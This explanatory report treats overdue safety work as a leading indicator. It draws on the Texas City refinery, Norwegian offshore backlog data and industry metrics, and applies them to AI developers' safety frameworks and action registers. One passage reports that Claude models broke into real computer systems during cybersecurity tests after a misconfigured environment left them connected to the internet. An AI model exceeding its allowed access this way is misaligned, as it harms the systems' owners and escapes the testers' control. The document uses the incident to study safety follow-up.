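# Overdue safety actions and deferred fixes as leading indicators at AI developers

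## What overdue safety work is and why plants count it

Overdue safety work is work that protects a hazardous operation and is still unfinished after its due date. In an oil refinery or chemical plant, it includes late equipment inspections, postponed repairs, and problems found in audits but not yet fixed. Plant managers count these items because neglected work can show that protection is weakening while there is still time to act. The practice and most of its vocabulary come from these plants. Companies that develop advanced AI models accumulate comparable work, such as tests to run before a release, weaknesses to fix, and protections to build, and counting it might give them the same kind of warning.

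### One valve and its due dates

A relief valve on a pressure vessel is held shut by a spring. If the pressure inside rises past a set limit, the valve opens and lets fluid out before the vessel bursts. The valve stays closed in normal operation, so one that has rusted shut can look just like a working one. To check, a technician takes the valve to a workshop bench and raises the pressure until it opens. These tests are usually 12 to 60 months apart for pressure vessels, according to *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2019), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, an industry-funded body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

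Suppose a plant tests one valve every five years and the next test is due on 1 March. That test is a safety action, a specific piece of safety work with an owner and a due date. The plant enters it in its action register, the single list of its safety actions with their dates and status. All open actions make up the backlog, whether or not they are late. If nobody has tested the valve by the end of 1 March, the test becomes an overdue action.

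Now suppose the maintenance manager sees in February that no crew will be free, and records a decision to do the test on 1 September instead, which is called a deferral. The test now has an original due date (1 March) and a current due date (1 September). In June it is overdue by the original date but not by the current one, so an overdue count means little unless the reader knows which date the plant used.

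Plant codes judge whether work is overdue by its current due date. API 510 is the pressure-vessel inspection code of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade body. *Overdue Equipment and Inspection Recommendations* (Reynolds, 2015) quotes the tenth edition, under which an inspection is overdue only if its date has passed and nobody has deferred it through a documented process. Staff must complete the deferral, including a risk assessment, before the due date. An inspector acting alone may defer an inspection by at most 10 percent of its interval or six months, whichever is less. Longer deferrals need management's agreement. Reynolds, an inspection consultant, warns that if deferrals are too easy to get, the list of them grows until the process is little better than letting equipment go overdue.

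Closure means marking an action as finished, and verified closure means that someone other than its owner has checked the work. Some defects leave the backlog through risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to leave a defect unfixed. For example, an engineer may judge a worn part tolerable and record a decision not to fix it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A count of overdue tests is a leading indicator, which measures the state of safeguards and safety work before any harm occurs. A lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already happened, such as injuries or leaks. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), argued for leading indicators in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). HSE said that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that senior managers are often surprised after a major accident to learn that controls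 they trusted had stopped working. It advised plants to pair a leading indicator with a lagging one for each important control.

Plants also count overdue safety work because a single site can go years without a catastrophe, whether its safety is getting better or worse. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Hopkins (2009) therefore recommends counting the undesired events themselves where they are frequent enough to calculate a rate, and using earlier signs only where they are not.

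Hopkins also found that people use the two terms loosely. An alarm that fails during a routine test is a leading indicator under HSE's formal definition but a lagging one in an example from the same guide. He concluded that the label matters little so long as the measure shows how well the controls are working. This confusion mostly doesn't affect overdue tests, which the usual examples class as leading. However, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015), the main guide that the 2019 document supplements, warns plainly that leading measures do not predict the future.

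### Two ways a backlog can signal danger

Overdue work can raise risk directly by leaving a broken safeguard in place. An untested relief valve may have stopped working, and the plant may find out only when the pressure rises. *Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis* (Gross and Harris, 2006) describes a valve on a chilled-water system that stayed in service for ten years because staff had overlooked its five-year test. The valve had corroded, and its spring had broken.

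The rest of Gross and Harris's data is less dramatic than that case. They analysed bench tests of 319 used valves from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy complex, and found that time in service made almost no difference to the pressure at which a valve opened. The fitted trend was 0.06 percent a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though small soft-seated valves in liquid service did drift by about 2.3 percent a year. The site later lengthened many of its test intervals. Even so, about 11 percent of the valves in the wider data set failed to open within 10 percent of their set pressure, and 1.9 percent counted as stuck shut, meaning they needed more than one and a half times that pressure. At that rate, a plant that tested 200 valves would expect about four stuck ones.

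For most valves, then, a test that runs a few months late probably adds little danger by itself. What the plant loses is the chance to find the few bad ones. (The study covered five to six years of service, so the result should not be stretched to a valve that has waited for ten.)

The IChemE Safety Centre's 2019 guidance is stricter and puts a relief valve past its certification date in the category "failed to danger", along with valves that open too late. This is a sensible rule for running a plant, because nobody should rely on an unchecked safeguard, but the valve may still work. Hopkins points out that a plant can fall behind on its tests while all its equipment works, or test on schedule and find that many items fail. The share of tests done on time measures only activity, so it should be reported with the share of tests that the equipment fails.

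There is less room for dispute when a plant already knows that something is broken. Rush (2026) reported in *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* that an inspection contractor had found a chemical tank at a Washington state paper mill unfit for service ten months before it failed and killed 11 people. Investigators were still determining the cause at the time of the report.

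Overdue work also signals risk indirectly. A plant that cannot keep up with its tests may be short of money, staff or attention, and such a shortage rarely affects only the items in the register. It also weakens safeguards that nobody has listed, such as careful handovers between shifts or time for an engineer to investigate an odd reading. The IChemE Safety Centre treats a low share of on-time inspections as a sign of trouble with planning, resources or culture, including a general acceptance that uninspected equipment can keep running. An HSE official whom Energy Voice quoted on the North Sea's maintenance backlog called poor maintenance management "a very strong indicator" of key failures in safety management. The official's view carries some weight as a regulator's judgement, but it is not a measurement.

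The indirect signal is also easier to misread, because a backlog grows both when staff fall behind and when they look harder and report more. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore wants the number of open items to hold steady or fall while the number of new items rises.

What a plant should record depends on whether it uses overdue work to judge direct danger or as an indirect signal. To judge direct danger, a manager has to know which safeguard is affected and how much depends on it, because one late test on a critical valve matters more than fifty late paint jobs. As an indirect signal, the fifty paint jobs count too, because they show that the crew cannot keep up.

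### The four tiers of RP 754

The best-known scheme for sorting such measures is API Recommended Practice 754, or RP 754. It goes back to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that BP and the oil refining and chemical sectors had no effective system of indicators (CSB, 2022). In 2007 it recommended that API help create a standard. API first issued RP 754 in 2010, and API (2026) announced the fourth edition in August.

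RP 754 has four tiers, with the gravest events at the top. The valve can appear in any of them.

| Tier | What it counts | The relief valve | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases, fires and explosions with the gravest consequences, such as a death or an official evacuation | The valve sticks, the vessel bursts and a worker dies | Public reporting |
| 2 | Similar events with lesser consequences | The valve sticks, a joint leaks and a worker needs medical treatment | Public reporting |
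| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of Tier 1 or 2 harm | Pressure runs too high and the valve opens as designed, or the valve fails its bench test | Internal |
| 4 | How well staff and management systems carry out safety work | The valve's test is overdue | Internal |

Overdue work belongs in Tier 4. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body founded by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Its Tier 4 examples include inspections of safety-critical equipment finished on time, overdue recommendations from hazard analyses, and action items past their assigned dates. A slide presentation by API (2024) has a similar list. CCPS counts a valve's failed bench test as a near miss, which belongs in Tier 3, so Hopkins's two measures, tests done late and tests failed,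 fall into neighbouring tiers.

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting because it has standardised them. It intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use because they are too site-specific to compare across the industry. A company that follows RP 754 must still keep measures at Tiers 3 and 4, but it defines them itself. API's annual survey collects only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, so the largest obvious source of industry data cannot show whether plants with more overdue work go on to have more accidents.

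### The same work at an AI developer

An AI developer's closest equivalent to an inspection code is its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what protections it will apply. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of these frameworks name a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit the developer to stronger protection when a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve include conditions for halting a deployment.

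Developers look for such capabilities with pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards and are due before the model is put to use. Anthropic, for example, ran trials to see how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as a classifier that blocks requests for weapons instructions, monitoring of how customers use the model, or protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Developers also assign people or automated systems, known as red teams, to attack the model and its safeguards. A weakness they find is called a red-team finding. When developers release the model, they publish a report on their tests and safeguards, called a system card or, by some developers, a model card.

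| At a plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Bench test of a relief valve | Pre-deployment evaluation of a safeguard |
| Hazard analysis and safety review before start-up | Pre-deployment evaluation of dangerous capabilities |
| Defect that an inspector reports, with a recommended repair | Red-team finding |
| Deferred repair of protective equipment | Postponed safeguard work |
| Inspection code and inspection plan | Safety framework |
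| Inspection records | System card |
| Running time with safety-critical equipment in a failed state | Exposure time: the time a model is in use while a known critical defect remains unfixed |

Some of these matches are much closer than others. The red-team finding matches well because in both settings a competent person has found a defect and the open question is when someone will fix it. Capability evaluations fit less well because they measure the hazard, whereas a bench test checks the protection. A developer that skips a capability evaluation does not know how strong its safeguards need to be. The system card is the loosest match. A plant updates its inspection records as the work goes on, whereas a system card describes a model around the time of release and may leave out work that was still unfinished.

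### Where the comparison weakens

AI models change much faster than pipes and vessels corrode. API 510, as summarised in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, limits the gap between internal inspections to ten years or half the vessel's remaining life, whichever is less, unless a risk assessment justifies another interval. A vessel with 12 years of life left needs an inspection within six. The rule works because steel usually thins slowly and inspectors can measure how fast. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or replace it in a few weeks, and an evaluation covers only the version tested. Retraining can also bring back a weakness that engineers had fixed, so even a verified fix may not hold in the next version.

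The same delay therefore matters differently at a plant and at an AI developer. Thirty days is less than 2 percent of a five-year test interval, but half the working life of a model that its developer replaces after two months. This difference should affect the indirect signal less than the direct one, because an understaffed team falls behind whether it maintains valves or classifiers.

The other difference is that plants base their due dates on intervals that people outside the plant recognise. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Pressure Relief Device Inspection* recommends testing relief valves every year in steam service, every three years for air and clean dry gases, and every five years for propane. Such intervals are partly convention, but they gave the Savannah River engineers a common starting point, which the engineers revised once they had enough test records.

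AI developers have no agreed inspection interval. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, and each of the nine developers had set its own terms. An overdue count depends as much on the deadlines a developer sets as on how quickly it does the work. A developer that allows itself six months to fix a red-team finding can report fewer overdue actions than one that allows two weeks, even if it takes longer to fix its findings.

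## Whether backlogs gave warning before past accidents and failures

An overdue count is only worth keeping if it worsens before harm occurs. At BP's Texas City refinery, auditors and managers recorded figures on unfinished safety work in the four years before the explosion of 23 March 2005, which led to RP 754. Those figures got worse over that period. Evidence that compares many sites is more limited. The best of it, from Norwegian oil and gas facilities, shows that backlogs and incidents are correlated, but not that the backlogs come first.

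### Texas City before the explosion

The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. While restarting a unit after a partial shutdown, operators overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the tower's level transmitter showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass for reading the level by eye was too dirty to use. Relief valves opened and sent liquid into a drum, which overflowed through its stack. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapour.

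By then the refinery had several measures of unfinished process-safety work, meaning work to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hazard-analysis recommendations still open | 9% of all those made since the analyses became mandatory |
| 2001 | Open hazard-analysis recommendations past their due dates | 15% |
| 2002 | Closure rate for process-safety actions (target 90%) | 95% |
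| March 2004 | Open process-safety actions past their due dates | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2004 | Process-safety actions completed | 63% |
| Whole of 2004 | Closure rate for process-safety actions (target 90%) | 79% |
| End of 2004 | Actions from incident investigations closed | 33% |

The 15 percent overdue in 2001 is a share of the 9 percent of recommendations still open, so only about 1.4 percent of all the recommendations were overdue. The age of the open items was more worrying, because some dated from the first hazard analyses in 1993. The 15 and 20 percent figures do not show a trend, since the 2001 figure covers only hazard-analysis recommendations. If the auditors used current rather than original due dates, any extensions would have lowered both percentages.

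The closure rate is better evidence because the refinery tracked it against one target. It fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery had also finished only a third of the actions its own incident investigations called for, although some may not yet have been due.

Lagging indicators were worsening over the same period. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three accidents in 2004 killed three workers. By then the trouble was visible without a count of overdue actions. The personal injury rate was the main figure that looked good, and in July 2004 the refinery reported it as the best ever. The closure rate was useful mainly because it contradicted the injury rate.

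One of the 2004 accidents followed directly from postponed work. In 2003 an inspector had recommended examining a furnace's outlet piping, but nobody did. Staff found thinning pipe there towards the end of a maintenance shutdown, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. It ruptured in March 2004, and the fire caused $30 million in damage. BP's investigators described an environment where people "justify putting off repairs to the future". If the recommendation had been in an action register with a due date, it could have shown up as overdue before the fire.

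The backlog was a sign of trouble at the refinery, but the figures would not have singled out the unit that exploded a year later. That unit had closed 31 percent of its incident-investigation actions, compared with 33 percent for the whole site, and no finding in the 2001 or 2004 audit mentioned it.

### Managers had the figures

In 2003 auditors told BP that safety actions at the site became overdue and stayed overdue without anyone intervening. Their first recommendation was that the leadership team treat overdue actions and late critical inspections as unacceptable. BP responded with a programme that dealt largely with workers' behaviour.

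The warnings then reached more senior managers. In September 2004 the process safety manager told the head of the refinery about the 63 percent completion rate, and a presentation to BP's refining leaders classed Texas City as high risk. Two BP vice-presidents heard about the poor closure rate in February 2005. In March, before the explosion, the operations manager raised it with a group executive, and the site added closing process-safety actions to its goals. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

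In late 2004, BP's refining leadership ordered a 25 percent budget cut for the following year, and the head of the refinery got less than half of it restored. Senior executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

BP had also had a similar experience before Texas City, when three accidents struck its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. In 2004, Texas City's own process safety manager co-wrote an article on the lessons, which recommended indicators for major hazards that would give early warning of deficiencies. After Texas City, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel found "striking" similarities between the two refineries, including the late completion of corrective actions from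 audits, peer reviews and past incident investigations.

Texas City therefore supports the claim that a closure rate can fall early enough for managers to act. It is weaker evidence that staff were finishing less work, because the process safety manager linked the fall to BP's removal of the closure rate from its bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have encouraged staff to finish more work, or only to report more of it as finished.

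### Work that never reached the count

Guides to indicators usually recommend that plants track late work on safety-critical equipment. At Texas City, that rule would have excluded the level instruments that failed, because nobody had put them on the refinery's list of critical instruments. Yet the 1993 hazard analysis had listed them as a safeguard against overfilling the tower, and a separate safety review had relied on them to conclude that overfilling was not a credible scenario. Investigators found no record of work on the level transmitter in the previous five years, but a gap like that doesn't count as overdue work if no test was scheduled.

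A broader list that covered repairs due before start-up would have included three of these faults. Managers knew before the restart that the level transmitter, the sight glass and a pressure valve were malfunctioning, and BP's own procedures did not allow the unit to be started with the faulty valve.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a misuse classifier. If the case for releasing a model depends on the classifier, overdue work on it matters even if nobody has labelled it critical.

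A count of overdue actions can miss work that nobody has recorded, as the trailers near the unit show. Under BP's rules, nobody should have moved into the double-wide office trailer for contractors until staff had resolved every action from its safety review. Contractors had occupied it since November 2004, and two actions were still open when the unit exploded. An overdue count might have included those two, but it would have included nothing for nine other trailers, which BP placed in the same area in early 2005 without any review. A plant that skips its hazard reviews can therefore have a shorter backlog than one that does them properly.

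The refinery's records of finished work were also unreliable. Its maintenance software did not require anyone to verify that a job was complete, and staff could close a job order without doing the work. Technicians often tested high-level alarms by pushing the float with a rod, a method that could pass a broken alarm even when the test was done on time. On the overflow drum, it concealed damage to the float. That damage probably kept the alarm from sounding on the day of the explosion.

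### Why accident reports are weak evidence

Specialists disagree about whether leading indicators predict failures. Manuel Gomez, the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations director, called them "likely predictors of serious process failures", according to ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*. The IChemE Safety Centre says they do not predict the future.

People studied the Texas City refinery's backlog so closely because the refinery exploded, so this case cannot show whether backlogs give warning of accidents. Researchers call this problem selection on the outcome. Investigators go where there has been an accident, and they can expect to find some overdue work at almost any large site. Testing whether backlogs give warning also requires counting the sites with large backlogs that had no accidents and the sites with small backlogs that did.

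In March 2004, a year before the explosion, BP's internal auditors came close to making such a comparison when they reviewed 35 audits from across the company, including the one that covered Texas City. They found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of the business units, and listed a lack of attention to closing actions and a backlog of maintenance items among the common deficiencies. This weakens the Texas City figures as a predictor, because if most of the audited units had similar faults, the faults alone could not have shown BP which unit was about to have a disaster.

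Some of those other units may only have been lucky. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without a process accident is not necessarily a sign that all is well. So neither a few accident-free sites nor one explosion is enough to show whether a backlog is a warning sign.

*A Study of Maintenance as a Cause to Incidents* (Metcalfe, Røed and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 public investigations of serious incidents in Norway's petroleum industry. The original investigators had concluded that maintenance contributed to 10 of the incidents. Metcalfe and her co-authors judged that it contributed to all 17, using a broader definition of maintenance that included planning, goals and analysis as well as the physical work. They did not apply this definition to facilities without incidents, and might well have found maintenance problems there too.

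The same researchers asked eight operating companies how far inadequate maintenance contributed to dangerous situations and incidents. Five answered "to a small extent", one "to a very small extent" and one "to a large extent", and the eighth did not specify. Operators have an interest in playing down the problem. They also had few routines for checking whether maintenance had contributed, since all eight kept maintenance and incident records in separate software. Neither the 17 out of 17 figure nor the operators' answers should carry much weight.

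### The Norwegian comparison

A better test compares facilities with and without growing backlogs. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, commissioned such a comparison from the research institute SINTEF and the consultancy Safetec, and published it in its *Risikonivå* for 2024. The researchers measured the hours of corrective maintenance (repairs) that each facility had identified but not carried out by the end of each year.

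The researchers first classified the backlog trend at fixed offshore facilities from 2019 to 2023. Two people judged the charts independently, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a calculation based on moving averages. The backlog was rising at 24 facilities and flat or falling at 36, while another 26 had too little data to classify. The researchers then counted four kinds of event over the same five years and divided the counts by hours worked.

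The onshore plants could not be sorted the same way because only one of the eight had a clear trend. The researchers instead compared the three plants with the largest backlogs against the rest, using data from 2015 to 2023. The table gives events per million working hours.

| Event | Offshore, rising backlog | Offshore, flat or falling | Ratio | Onshore, larger backlog | Onshore, smaller backlog | Ratio |
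|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbon leaks | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.23 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Personal injuries | 6.53 | 4.74 | 1.4 | 4.23 | 3.79 | 1.1 |
| Crane and lifting incidents | 3.49 | 2.81 | 1.2 | 4.58 | 2.02 | 2.3 |
| Dropped objects | 11.73 | 9.93 | 1.2 | 7.14 | 6.79 | 1.1 |

The study's greatest strength is that all eight ratios point in the same direction. The leak figures are the most relevant to major accidents, and at first sight the difference is striking, with leak rates nearly twice as high at facilities where the backlog was growing.

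However, the offshore leak figure rests on only 20 leaks, 13 of them at facilities with rising backlogs. The published counts and rates imply that the two groups worked almost the same number of hours, roughly 63 million and 62 million. If both groups had the same risk, 13 or more of the 20 leaks would fall in the rising group by chance about one time in seven. A rough 95 percent interval for the true ratio of leak rates runs from about 0.7 to nearly 5, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a large one.

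Those working hours also weaken another of the study's comparisons. The researchers point out that facilities with rising backlogs made up 40 percent of the total but had 58 percent of the injuries and 55 percent of the dropped objects. Since these facilities accounted for about half of the working hours, 50 percent is a fairer benchmark than 40, and against it the excess in dropped objects is small.

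The injury difference is harder to attribute to chance, because it involves about 700 injuries, but something other than backlogs could explain it. Two of the eight offshore operators held 94 percent of the backlog hours, so comparing facilities partly means comparing those two companies with the other six. Differences between the companies' fields, workforces or reporting habits could produce the same pattern. Facility age may also matter, since about half of the facilities aged 16 to 30 years had rising backlogs, compared with about a third of younger and older ones.

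The most serious weakness for anyone who wants a warning is that the researchers measured the backlog trend and the incidents over the same five years. A leak in 2020 could count as an incident at a "rising" facility even if most of the rise came in 2022 and 2023. The result is an association that a manager in 2020 could not have used as a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a fault may lie hidden for years before it contributes to an incident, and that the delay may differ by type of incident. Incidents can also add to the backlog by creating repair work, though they think this effect is small.

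The onshore results are weaker than they look in the table. The three plants with larger backlogs accounted for about two-thirds of all hours worked, and once the researchers adjusted for hours, most of the eight plants had similar backlogs. The comparison is therefore largely between big plants and small ones. Havtil has since found that companies misreported some onshore leaks from 2020 to 2023, including some too small to meet the reporting criteria.

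National totals don't clearly support the idea either. The offshore backlog grew by about 8.5 percent in 2024, after several years of growth, but near misses have so far not risen with it. There were 32 offshore near misses with major-accident potential in 2024, in line with the roughly 30 a year that Havtil has recorded since 2013. The backlog could still have a delayed effect, and improvements elsewhere could have offset any harm it did.

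Another limitation of the Norwegian study is that it provides almost no evidence on whether overdue actions, counted by current due date, give warning. Its measure covers the whole backlog, and in 2023 only 2 percent of the offshore hours and 3.5 percent of the onshore hours were past their current due dates. Deferrals can keep that share low, and inspectors found one work order that an operator had postponed 15 times since 2018.

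In May 2022, gas escaped through holes in two pipes on the Statfjord B platform as the operator, Equinor, restarted it after a maintenance shutdown. Offshore Engineer's *Probe into Gas Leaks on Statfjord B Platform* reported that the regulator, Havtil, found serious breaches of the rules. According to Havtil, corrosion had probably eaten through the pipes before the restart. Staff had been reporting the need for repairs since 2019, but Equinor delayed the work by moving its deadline. Counting overdue repairs by their original due dates could have exposed the delay.

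### Broken equipment or an overstretched organisation

The Norwegian data also offer a rough way to distinguish between the two reasons a backlog might matter. If unrepaired equipment causes the extra incidents, most of them should have technical causes. If the backlog reflects a shortage of staff or poor planning, incidents with operational causes should rise as well.

The results are mixed. Facilities with rising backlogs had 51 percent of the lifting incidents with technical causes, about equal to their share of the hours, and 54 percent of those with operational causes. Dropped objects showed the reverse, with 57 percent of the technical cases and 53 percent of the operational ones. Onshore, plants with larger backlogs had a lower rate of dropped objects with technical causes, at 1.34 per million hours against 1.71. These figures cannot fully separate the two explanations, because one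 incident could have both kinds of cause, but they make it hard to argue that broken equipment accounts for the whole difference.

Workers' answers to Havtil's regular survey fit the second explanation better. Across 56 offshore facilities in 2023, workers at facilities with larger backlogs agreed more strongly that deficient maintenance had reduced safety. The correlation was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. Employees at facilities with rising backlogs also gave more negative answers to 30 of the survey's 40 questions on safety. Maintenance workers who reported too few staff, or conflicts between safety and efficiency, were more likely to say that poor maintenance had harmed safety.

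These answers suggest that the backlog reflects a real condition in the workplace, since staff notice it too. But the backlog may not add much, because a manager who wants to know whether staff are overstretched could ask them, and might find out sooner. At Texas City, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" two months before the explosion. However, a company can track its backlog every week, which is more often than it can run a survey.

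The link between the Norwegian backlog and workers' opinions was clearest below about 40,000 hours per facility. Above that level, workers' opinions seemed to stop getting worse. If the pattern is real, growth in the backlog matters most while the backlog is still fairly small, and a facility with a huge backlog may show little further change before an accident. The researchers picked the 40,000-hour mark by looking at the chart, so it is not a sound basis for a threshold.

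### Repairs that cause leaks

Clearing a backlog carries its own risk, which complicates any comparison between late work and accidents. *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations* (Vinnem and Røed, 2015) covers all 78 reported Norwegian offshore process leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second from 2008 to 2014. About 60 percent happened while people were working on equipment that is normally under pressure. The most common activity at the time was preventive maintenance, the routine work meant to stop equipment from failing.

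Testing a relief valve can reduce risk by revealing that it is stuck, but someone has to open up the plant to do the test, which can cause a leak. According to *Maintenance of petroleum process plant systems as a source of major accidents?*, recertifying relief valves leads to about one hydrocarbon leak a year on Norwegian offshore installations. The leaks come from mistakes in isolating a valve before the work or putting it back afterwards. The 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea also began with maintenance of a relief valve.

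Some of the extra incidents at Norwegian facilities with growing backlogs may therefore have come from crews trying to catch up. The researchers suggested that a large backlog could lead to more maintenance activity. They adjusted for total working hours but not for the amount of maintenance, so they could not tell a facility that neglected its repairs from one that was rushing through them. Telling crews to clear the backlog quickly could help in the first case but do harm in the second.

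The same ambiguity affects accident statistics. Metcalfe and colleagues cite earlier research by Okoh and Haugen that linked maintenance to 44 percent of 183 major accidents in the US and Europe. That figure can include accidents where maintenance was done badly rather than late, so it can't be read as the share of accidents that a backlog would have foreshadowed.

### The study that is missing

No good study appears to have tested whether overdue actions predict harm at refineries or offshore platforms. Such a study would record each site's overdue actions at the start of a year, by original due date, and then count the harm in the following years. It would include sites that had no accidents, and adjust for operator, hours worked and age of equipment.

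There are often records that could be used to test whether safety backlogs precede accidents. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare ‘alarming’ safety failings in North Sea* drew on 28 inspection letters covering 15 installations and reported that British inspectors had found individual installations with thousands of hours of safety-critical work outstanding. The letters show that large backlogs exist, but not whether those installations go on to leak more than others. Bank supervisors and software companies also keep dated lists of unfixed problems that could support similar tests.

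Such a study would be slow because accidents are rare. If a growing backlog doubled the rate of offshore leaks, researchers comparing two groups with equal working hours would need a little over 70 leaks for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 60 Norwegian facilities had 20 leaks in five years, so the study would take about 18 years. Explosions on the scale of Texas City are even rarer, so studying them would take longer.

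A company can learn faster from events that happen often. The same Norwegian facilities recorded 1,349 dropped objects in five years, enough to detect quite modest differences. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that a company reconsider whether it has chosen useful leading measures if those measures improve greatly over time and lagging ones do not. An AI developer could compare overdue work on a classifier with the number of successful attempts to get past it over the next few months.

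Even a good result from that check would not establish that backlogs warn of disasters, because disasters and frequent failures can have different causes. At Texas City, BP's executives watched injuries, which were frequent enough to measure. They took the falling injury rate to mean that the refinery was becoming safer, while leaks were rising and repairs were going undone.

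## Choosing which safety actions to record and when each is due

Chemical companies rate follow-up on safety actions among their most useful measures. CCPS's 2013 *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey* received replies from 43 companies, 41 of which used leading indicators. Thirty-one companies said which measures worked best, and CCPS grouped their answers into three unranked areas: following up on actions, learning from near misses and other deviations, and showing management the figures. The most widely used indicators were late or extended actions from audits (34 companies) and from hazard analyses (33). Only seven companies tracked how long a plant ran with failed safety-critical equipment, which is the plant equivalent of exposure time.

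The survey shows what managers found useful, but CCPS did not check their answers against accident rates. Some companies in the survey had stopped counting audit findings because they did not think the number improved performance. Others said that loosely worded definitions led their sites to count different things.

An AI developer should therefore decide what goes into its action register before it calculates anything. The first steps, in order, are to collect the work, write each piece as an entry, mark the safety-critical entries, look for missing ones, set due dates, and agree on how to defer them.

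### Where the entries come from

Most entries will come from the developer's safety framework, its evaluation plans, findings from red teams and outside reviewers, incident reviews, and requests from regulators and other officials.

Some framework promises are easy to record. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. The company must also update its board every quarter on reports that staff may have broken the policy. Evaluation plans are even easier to record, but each test needs its own entry, because a single entry for "finish the evaluations" would not show which test was late.

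Outside reviewers often give a judgement rather than a task. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone has to turn that finding into a task that can be completed, such as repeating the assessment with evidence agreed in advance.

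The entry should also note what the reviewer could see. METR had extensive non-public data for that review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from about two weeks earlier, was based only on the company's internal report.

Incident reviews quickly lead to promised actions, often without due dates. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests, because a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said that the company was analysing the incidents in depth and planned an independent review by METR. It gave no date for either, but promised to share more in the coming weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment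 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) followed nine days later with the company's own analysis and another undated plan, to assess a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Anthropic may have set dates internally. Developers should record each such plan, with a due date, on the day they publish it.

A developer can record officials' requests almost word for word. For example, a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the incidents, including whether the three were the only ones. Each unanswered question becomes an entry, due when the official wants the reply. The same method works for regulators' requests.

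### Promises that cannot be entered as they stand

Much of what developers promise in their safety frameworks is too vague to record in a register. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for how developers identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Two researchers split the initial scoring, giving each framework 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

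Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. The researchers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

The scores on individual criteria are more relevant to a register than the totals. No developer scored above 10 percent on measurable targets for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Meta, for example, wrote of reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. Without a measurable target, no one can show that the work is finished or that it is late.

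The totals do not measure the share of promises that a register could hold, because a framework also loses points for omitting a topic. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they scored documents rather than practice. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

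Anthropic's current version still mixes promises that staff could enter today with others that they could not.

| Promise in version 3.4, paraphrased | Can it go in the register? |
|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes. One came out in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027 |
| Commission an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year | Yes, once someone fixes the date |
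| Regularly review how the company carries out the policy | Not until someone sets an interval |
| Work toward comprehensive public review of Risk Reports by outsiders | No, because nothing marks the work as finished |
| Strive not to weaken safety goals merely because the company cannot meet them | No, because it is an intention and not a piece of work |

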